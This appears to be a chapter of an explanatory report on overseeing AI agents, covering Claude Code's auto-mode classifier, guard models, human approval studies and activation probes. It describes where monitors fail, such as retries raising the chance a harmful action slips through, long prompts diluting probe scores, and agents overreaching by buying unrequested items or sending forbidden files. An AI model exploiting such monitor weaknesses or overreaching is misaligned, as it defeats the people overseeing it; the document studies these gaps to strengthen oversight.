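Leaving out tool results makes some actions harder to check. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent got the ID from a query or made it up. The problem would be worse for the shop, because its order record reaches the agent as a tool result. A judge without tool results would receive the complaint and the call for 400 euros, but not the price of 40 euros.

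The shop can solve this by having its own code, rather than the agent, fetch the price from the database and pass it to the judge. Similarly, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Anthropic's Claude Code now checks the state of the files itself and reports it to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private. On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) attributes most of the improvement to added context of this kind. Judges in other designs probably also need a few verified facts more than they need the whole transcript.

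### An independent test

Ambiguous requests are much harder for auto mode than ordinary traffic. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 requests written so that the user's aim was clear but its exact scope was not. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers that includes other people's jobs. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. The classifier checked 160 of them, missing 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. Over all 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful ones, partly because the other 93 were of a type that it allows without a check.

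These figures don't contradict the 17%. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they say the two rates aren't comparable. A language model graded the actions, but a person who re-graded 50 of them agreed with it on 44. The test used the April version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed.

The result fits the classifier's inputs. It receives only messages and commands, and usually can't determine from these whether a particular job belongs to the user, because that information is in the company's systems. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies instead on how sweeping a command looks. In their data, the miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide group, though they caution that the mix of tasks explains part of the difference.

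In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study with human testers. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, pointed out that the other 11% were not blocked, and asked for more independent confirmation of the company's results on prompt injection.

### What follows a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The session continues, so a false alarm usually requires one retry.

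After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops relying on the classifier and asks the user. If false alarms were independent, a harmless session would reach twenty denials after about 5,000 checked actions at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but after about 235 at the 8.5% rate of the fast filter alone. Long tasks using only that filter would therefore regularly end in manual approval. In practice, false alarms cluster. For example, if a company hasn't listed its own file server as trusted, every upload to it may look like a leak, which can quickly lead to three denials in a row.

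Limits on retries also matter for harmful actions, since each retry gives the classifier another chance to miss one. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but an agent with unlimited retries would be a concern even with a good classifier.

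At launch, Claude Code ended the run at these limits if no person was present to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but an unattended agent now keeps working. This means a few false alarms no longer end a long overnight job. It also removes the only automatic stop for an agent that keeps trying, so a deployer that runs agents unattended may want its own code to count denials and end the run.

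### How rare harm changes the picture

Whether a false-positive rate of 8.5% is tolerable for a filter that catches 93% of harmful actions depends on the base rate, the share of all checked actions that are harmful. Anthropic hasn't published a base rate, so this example assumes that 50 of every 10,000 checked actions are harmful. The fast filter alone then catches about 47 of the 50 harmful actions (93.4%) and blocks about 846 of the 9,950 harmless ones (8.5%). The table repeats the calculation for both stages together and for a base rate ten times lower.

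| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Design | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Fast filter alone | about 47 | about 846 | 5% |
| 50 | Both stages | about 41 | about 40 | 51% |
| 5 | Fast filter alone | about 5 | about 850 | 0.5% |
| 5 | Both stages | about 4 | about 40 | 9% |

The number of false alarms is almost the same in the upper and lower halves of the table, because nearly all the actions are harmless in both, but the number of catches falls by 90%. A checkpoint whose alarms are right half the time at one company could therefore be wrong nine times out of ten at another, even with the same error rates.

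This matters most if a person has to look at each alarm. At 30 seconds each, the 81 or so alarms from both stages take about 40 minutes to review, while the 893 from the filter alone take nearly seven and a half hours. With the filter alone, 19 alarms in 20 are false, so the reviewer would come to expect false alarms and be less prepared to recognise a real one.

The figures are rough because they combine a false-positive rate from ordinary traffic with a miss rate from 52 selected cases. Given the confidence interval above, both stages might catch between 35 and 45 of the 50.

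### Where to set the threshold

*TRACE* (2026), a test set for guard models, describes what each error costs. False positives make a product less useful, and false negatives expose people to harmful content. A deployer that can put a price on both can calculate where to block. Let q be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes through, and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the action costs q × L on average and blocking it costs (1 − q) × c, so the deployer should block when

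q > c / (c + L)

For the shop, a missed 400-euro refund loses 360 euros. If a false alarm costs only 50 cents of an employee's time, the gate should hold any refund with more than a 0.14% chance (about 1 in 700) of being wrong. If a false alarm instead drives away a customer worth 40 euros in future profit, that threshold rises to 10%. The threshold therefore depends as much on what happens after a block as on the size of the possible loss. A gate that sends doubtful cases to a person can be much stricter than one that refuses them outright.

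The formula needs a probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. For example, only half of the actions that score 0.9 might be harmful. The deployer can check this by comparing scores with outcomes on its own labelled cases. A yes-or-no judge gives no score, so the deployer chooses between whole designs or settings instead.

In auto mode, if 50 of 10,000 actions are harmful, using the strict filter alone instead of both stages catches about 5 more of them and adds about 806 false alarms. The filter alone is then the better design only if a miss costs more than about 155 times as much as a false alarm. If only 5 of the 10,000 are harmful, a miss has to cost more than about 1,560 times as much. For the shop, a miss costs 720 times as much (360 euros against 50 cents). If its checkpoint had the same error rates, the shop should use the filter alone in the first case and both stages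 in the second. It therefore needs to estimate how often its agent goes wrong before choosing, which is another reason to read a random sample of the logs.

Guard models offer a similar choice. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe and its loose mode treats it as safe. The same model could serve a children's homework site in strict mode and a forum for crime writers in loose mode.

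Stricter checks can raise false positives much more than they reduce misses. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, auto mode was more cautious when an action affected shared or production systems. False positives nearly quadrupled in those cases, from 9.2% to 34.8%, while misses fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a risky action instead of denying it.

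### Failing open and failing closed

A checkpoint can also return no verdict if the classifier times out or gives an unreadable answer. A checkpoint fails open if it then lets the item through, and fails closed if it blocks the item.

In auto mode, Claude Code denies an action if the classifier gives no verdict on it. If the agent has handed part of its task to a second agent, the classifier also reviews that agent's work at the end. But if the classifier is unavailable for this final review, the second agent's report goes through with a note to verify the work. That seems defensible, since each of the second agent's actions has already passed through the usual checks.

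Claude Code applies the same logic when the person is absent. If a command would, for example, delete the user's home directory, Claude Code shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody responds.

Checkpoints can interfere with each other. Anthropic now runs many of these reviews on its own servers and sends the verdicts with the model's response. If a company's gateway cuts short or rewrites the response, Claude Code may be unable to read the verdict and will then deny harmless actions.

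The choice between failing open and failing closed, like the choice of threshold, depends on the harm from letting errors through and the harm from holding outputs back. The case for failing closed is strongest when an error would do a lot of harm and a delay would do little. Suppose the shop's refund check is down for an hour, when about 42 of the day's 1,000 refunds arrive. At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, failing open would lose about 150 euros on average. Failing closed would lose almost nothing, because the shop pays its refunds at midnight and can run the check before then. But if a filter on chat replies fails closed, every customer goes without a reply for an hour, so the shop might prefer to send a fixed message with a phone number.

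The deployer should test whichever option it chooses by switching the classifier off. Error handling is easy to get wrong, and if a gate fails open by accident, everything looks normal until someone counts the classifier's verdicts.

### Why the scores of guard models don't rank them

A deployer that doesn't want to build its own classifier can download a guard model. Developers usually report a guard's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error:

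F1 = 2H / (2H + F + M)

where H is the number of harmful items caught, F the number of false alarms and M the number of misses. Developers often multiply the result by 100, so that a perfect guard scores 100.

The same guard can have very different scores on different test sets. *RealGuard* (2026) lists results for two versions of Llama Guard on users' requests, and *Predict, Don't React* (2026) lists results for Qwen3Guard on models' answers:

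| Guard model | What it classifies | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Requests | 54.0 (ToxicChat) | 99.5 (SimpleSafetyTests) |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | Requests | 51.2 (ToxicChat) | 98.5 (SimpleSafetyTests) |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, loose mode | Complete answers | 64.2 (SRLHF) | 93.7 (XSTest) |
| Qwen3Guard Stream, 8B, loose mode | Answers as they stream | 63.1 (SRLHF) | 88.9 (XSTest) |

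It makes some sense to compare scores within one column, where they come from the same test set. The newer Llama Guard scores slightly below the older one on both sets shown here, and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores a few points lower because it has to judge text before it is complete. But scores differ far more between test sets than between models, so comparing one guard's 98 with another's 64 would be very little use if the scores came from different sets.

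The base rate is again part of the reason. Suppose a guard blocks 10% of harmless prompts and misses 10% of harmful ones. If 500 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, it catches 450, misses 50 and raises 50 false alarms, which gives it a score of 90. If only 50 of the 1,000 are harmful, the same guard catches 45, misses 5 and raises 95 false alarms, and its score falls to 47. A program that blocks everything would score 100 on a set with no harmless prompts.

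Test sets also differ in what they count as harmful, and some of their labels are wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another open-weight guard, reviews 1,420 apparent errors from its English tests and concludes that in 77% of the apparent misses the prompt was harmless, such as an obvious exaggeration or a paraphrasing exercise. If a guard seems to miss 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 77 of those labels are wrong, its real miss rate is about 2.5% instead of 10%. However, rechecking only a model's apparent errors finds the wrong labels that lower its score, but not those that raise it.

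Reporting choices also make scores harder to compare. The averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* use whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each test set, but a deployer has to pick one mode in advance. *Predict, Don't React* compares its own new measurements with scores for earlier guards copied from those guards' publications.

Even on the same items, guards with similar F1 scores can behave differently. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, report that their company's guard has almost the same F1 score as the best open-weight guard but raises less than half as many false alarms on harmless prompts. If so, it probably misses more harmful prompts, since otherwise its F1 score would be higher. It might well suit a shop that answers mostly polite complaints but not a service for teenagers.

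The shop could instead run two or three guards on its own past messages. A thousand random messages would give a good estimate of the false-positive rate, but if only ten of them are harmful and a guard misses one, its true miss rate could be between about 2% and 40%. To measure misses, the shop has to collect harmful messages deliberately over months, as Anthropic did with its 52 actions.

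## When do human reviewers catch errors?

Many of the checkpoints described so far end with a person who reads a request and approves or refuses it. These reviewers also miss errors, and in one large test they did so at a far higher rate than the classifier.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published the test in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

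The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked only about 5%. The rate for auto mode's classifier stayed the same however long the session was.

Anthropic also compared the verdicts command by command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and the tester blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers follow from the totals:

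| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers blocked only 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. Presumably some commands had no obvious signs of harm for either to detect.

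In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were harmful. Users' responses to plans are stronger evidence about whether people review what they approve. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read them. Some of those rejections are probably requests for a different approach, so 39% isn't the rate at which users catch errors.

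A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. Without a classifier, the model's actions would often go unreviewed for these users.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells auto mode, the product that did better in this test. The testers weren't working on their own code, and people might read more carefully when their own database is at stake. The test measures misses on only one blatant command per person, so it is weak evidence about subtle errors, such as a refund of 400 euros instead of 40. The results also include no false-positive rate for either side, though auto mode's was low in Anthropic's earlier test.

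Part of the drop from 17% to 5% could reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue, unless the vendor randomly assigned when the swap happened. Testers who get through 50 prompts may be people who approve quickly anyway.

Still, to match the classifier, people would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands on their own projects as the testers caught in the study.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions deserves much less weight, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and those who do risky work may prefer manual approval. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the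 auto mode sessions.

Using only flagged sessions is a bigger problem. Suppose each mode leads to ten serious incidents in 10,000 sessions, but the safety systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. The share of flagged sessions with a serious incident is then 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, although the two modes are equally risky.

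Willison (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion about prompts. He thinks confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe.

### Catch rates in other studies

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt caught 45% of the violations.

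In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the visible checks in two, and passed those checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of this overreach.

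| Study | What people reviewed | How many items were wrong | Wrong items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands from a coding agent | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed its checks | Two of four | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Requests from an office agent | Six of twelve | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Actions of a personal assistant | Seven of 18 | 60% |

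People did worst where errors were rarest, but the studies also differ in participants, stakes and kinds of error, so they can't isolate the effect of rarity. Still, a test in which half the items are wrong may be a poor guide to how well a deployer's own reviewers will perform. If 1% of the shop's refunds are wrong, its employees' situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

### Why people miss errors

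The more a system does by itself, the less skill and awareness its operators keep for when they have to step in, which Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight needs. Citing Green's work on human oversight policies, they also argue that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable. Governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do, but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at every decision.

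Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality. Participants still handed over 43 solutions with hidden defects, and for 34 of them (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they were would therefore not have identified the misses. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, since they were higher on the tasks where people caught the defect.

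Vigilance also falls with repetition. The testers' decline over a session could come from tiredness, but after fifty harmless prompts they may also have come to expect the next one to be harmless, and a break wouldn't correct that expectation. A visible failure seems to restore attention only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the difference in detection remained after an adjustment for that.

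*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review. It can go unnoticed for a long time because reviewers keep approving actions and nothing visibly fails.

Some errors get past even a rested and suspicious reviewer because the reviewer lacks situation awareness, an understanding of the system's current state and what the next action would do to it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. A reviewer who is shown only the next action can't see where the file's contents came from, and so can't tell that sending it would break the user's instruction.

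*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

Over a longer period, reviewers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire it. In the programming study, beginners caught 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits the idea that people need skill in the underlying task to review it well, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. None of these experiments followed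 reviewers over months, so they can't show whether using agents erodes that skill.

Care in one kind of review doesn't necessarily carry over to another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The data are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent developers in general, but the results give little support to the idea that warning reviewers about risks makes them careful.

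### Changes that might help reviewers

If repeated prompts wear people out, a deployer can ask for approval less often and cover more work each time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and shows all its changes together. The rejection rate for plans also suggests that this helps, but it comes from usage data, not an experiment. But in one condition of Yan's experiment, a model let eight harmless actions through and people decided on the other ten, seven of which were overreach. They blocked 54% of the overreach, no better than the 60% in the group that decided on all 18. The whole study took participants only about eleven minutes, though, so fatigue may not have had time to affect their decisions.

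There is better evidence for giving reviewers more information. Hossain and colleagues compared four screens, with 20 people using each:

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The same, plus the exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
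| The facts of the third screen, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The fourth screen added none, but it put the restriction next to a statement such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the supporting events. Its advantage over the full log is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer wrong approvals to 4 points more. The fourth screen also assumes that the software has correctly traced the file's origin. If the software misses a connection, the reviewer sees a clear summary that omits the important part.

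None of these screens recommended an answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether reviewers should see the evidence before a recommendation. Showing the evidence first is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to agree with a judgment seen before forming one's own. At the shop, an employee could read the complaint and the order record, enter an amount, and only then see the agent's proposal. If the employee enters 40 and the agent proposed 400, the software can detect the difference even if the employee overlooks it. This takes longer than clicking "approve", and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports early evidence that people may like systems less when they reduce overreliance.

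A deployer can also plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic's experiment used this method. It works even where real errors are rare, but it needs a fair number of planted cases. If an employee catches 16 of 20 planted refunds, the true catch rate could be from about 56% to 94%. The shop would also have to make sure that no approved test refund is paid out.

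It is less clear whether planted errors improve attention. In the programming study, participants caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first solutions had performed. The feedback may explain the improvement, but so may practice. Planted errors and similar measures are also a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results for purposes other than protecting oversight.

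Rotation and enforced breaks are meant to counter the decline in reviewers' catch rate over a session. The idea is based partly on older research into how people monitor automated systems, but none of the agent experiments above tested whether a break restores the catch rate. The benefit may also be limited. By Anthropic's figures, testers would still have missed about 83% of the dangerous commands if rotation had kept them all as alert as they were at the start of a session.

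In theory, a second reader could help more. If each of two people independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). The experiments above didn't test pairs of human readers, but the testers' errors were not independent of the classifier's. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, and would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated. The errors of two employees with the same training and the same screen may overlap even more. A second reader who sees different evidence, such as the payment record instead of the agent's summary, probably helps more than one who sees the same page.

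### How many alerts can one person handle?

In the earlier example, the 81 alerts from a classifier like auto mode's took 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. But if the reviewer has to open the order, read the conversation and check the courier's record, three minutes is more realistic, and the work takes

81 × 3 = 243 minutes

or about four hours. The 893 alerts from the fast filter alone would take almost 45 hours. At six hours of review per person per day (an assumption, and perhaps a generous one), the shop would need one reviewer in the first case and eight in the second.

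Alerts also don't arrive evenly. If 40 of the 81 come in within one hour, reviewing them takes two hours, so the last one waits for about an hour. That delay is acceptable for a refund but too long for a customer in a live chat. A reviewer with a growing queue is likely to speed up, going from three minutes per alert back to thirty seconds.

Reviewers catch fewer errors when they spend less time, though it is hard to say how many fewer. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time went into repairing the code after finding the defect, so the gap overstates how much longer detection takes.

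Reviewers' workload also depends on the system they review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 cases a day and three minutes per review, that is a difference of almost five hours of work a day, which a deployer would miss by comparing the systems only on accuracy.

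More review can make a system less safe if it exhausts the reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each additional review, until reliability reached a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 72% of actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through.

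The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan didn't fit to data from real people. Anthropic's testers also got worse with repetition, but they were far from perfect at the start. A real team would therefore have to measure its own best number of alerts, for instance by planting errors early and late in a shift.

### Approve each action, or set rules and audit?

Given these results, a deployer could have people set rules beforehand and audit the outcomes afterwards, instead of approving each action. Coding tools are already moving away from such approvals. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would also default to auto mode on those plans a week later, and that it would email administrators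 of Enterprise accounts before changing their default.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes human approval of each action as "already showing strain" and cites Microsoft's argument that people should review only uncertain or higher-impact actions. Willison would rely less on human or automated reviewers and run agents without access to data and tools that could do harm.

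The main experimental evidence for reviewing each action, rather than setting rules in advance, comes from Yan. Before the simulated day began, one group of participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information). This group blocked 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that decided on each action individually. After adjusting for other factors, the difference was about 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

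The rules failed mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the moment of action. They then approved two thirds of the overreach that came up. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's explicit approval and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. It is unclear why this group approved more readily than the others. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

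However, the experiment is weaker evidence about rules in general than its headline result suggests, because its categories were coarse. Spending money, for example, covered the airport ride the user had requested as well as the lounge pass, so a "never" rule would have blocked both and "ask" was a sensible choice. The shop's rule against refunding more than the customer paid avoids this problem because it blocks only wrong refunds. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether someone can state in advance what makes an action wrong. A rule is better than a tired employee when they can, but otherwise, whatever the policy is called, a person still has to make the decision.

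In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. If a tool lets users turn repeated approvals into a permanent rule, a few careless approvals can become company policy. They also recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing a single action or a whole approach, so that the agent doesn't try a variant of something the user meant to rule out.

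Human approval still seems worthwhile for a few consequential actions, as long as the reviewer has the relevant records and enough time. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

In a "set rules and audit" approach, the auditing is easy to neglect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write. Although 53% restricted what their agents could access, only 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

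## What can an organisation do with a model it hosts itself?

Rules, judges and approval screens work on text and tool calls, so a deployer can build them around almost any model, including one run by another company. A deployer that hosts its own model can also intervene while the model is computing its answer.

To produce one token, the serving software passes the text so far through the model's layers (dozens in a large model). Each layer computes a new list of activations for every token. The model uses the last list to score every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these scores to pick the next one. An organisation that controls this software can measure or change the activations, rule out certain tokens, or stop after any token. If it holds the weights, it can also keep them unchanged for years. AI laboratories host their own models, and much of the evidence from live products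 comes from them.

### Scoring activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input instead of text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Like other classifiers, the probe triggers if its score is above a chosen threshold.

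Suppose the shop wants to detect messages that threaten its staff, and its model has only three activations per token. Training has produced the weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.0) and the constant b = −1.5. A threatening message gives h = (2, −1, 0.5), so

s = 0.8 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1) + 1.0 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.1

An angry but harmless complaint gives h = (0.5, 1, 0.2) and a score of −1.4. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags the threat but not the complaint. A real model has thousands of activations per token in each layer, but the calculation is the same.

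The shop would find w and b by training on labelled messages, as with any classifier, but using the activations as input instead of the text. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), tens to hundreds of examples can be enough. Developers nearly always have a language model write the examples, because real ones are scarce for what they most want to detect.

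Probes add little computation because they use activations the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

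A deployer can therefore run many probes at once. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 of them inside vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, which kept 97–98% of its normal throughput. The probes use a sparse autoencoder, a program that converts activations into a longer list of features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Each probe is a short logical rule, such as "feature A appears and feature B doesn't", so an auditor can read it and notice if it relies on a coincidence in the training data. But the probes averaged only about 80% accuracy across 24 tasks. If harm were as rare as in the earlier examples, nearly all their alarms would be false.

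### From a score to a usable alarm

Researchers often report a probe's quality as its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. Suppose 6% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 94% score lower than every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.94, but if the deployer can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of harmless cases, the threshold must be so high that the probe misses every harmful case.

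*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a probe that predicted whether an agent would follow an instruction injected into a tool result. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92. Gao gave the agent ten attempts at each case and set the threshold so that at most 5% of cases should have a false alarm on any safe attempt. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and so treats the result as insufficiently supported. On two other test sets, monitors that combined activations with text caught 64% and 72% of the harmful cases with the 5% limit on false alarms.

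Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten checks (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% over twenty. If the probe checks every tool call, an agent that makes twenty calls per task would set off an alarm in most harmless tasks. The shop should measure false alarms per customer case, since an employee has to review each flagged case.

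It also needs enough harmless cases to set the threshold. To be 95% confident that at most a share a of harmless cases will trigger the alarm, the shop needs at least

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − a)

independent harmless cases, which is 59 for a 5% rate. For 0.4%, the false-positive rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, it is 748. Even then, the threshold holds only for cases like those in the sample. In Gao's experiment, thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on new cases.

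### Probes in live products

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to its Gemini models. Because harmful requests are very rare, the researchers set each probe's threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and also tested them on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

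The simplest probe averages the score over all tokens, and it failed on long prompts. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −2. A 100-token request in a 200-token prompt gives an average of 1.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of −1.999, almost the same as the −2 the prompt would score without it. Using the highest token scores instead avoids this dilution, but each harmless token then adds another chance of a false alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

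| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| A probe using the highest token scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

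The selected probe did about as well as the judge at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It wrongly flagged fewer legitimate cybersecurity questions than the judge (6.7% against 14.1%), but missed more harmful conversations that developed over several turns (26% against 14%). Using the judge only for the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

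Google has since put such probes into the live version of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues don't report how well the probes work there, and they tested them only on prompts, not on the model's answers.

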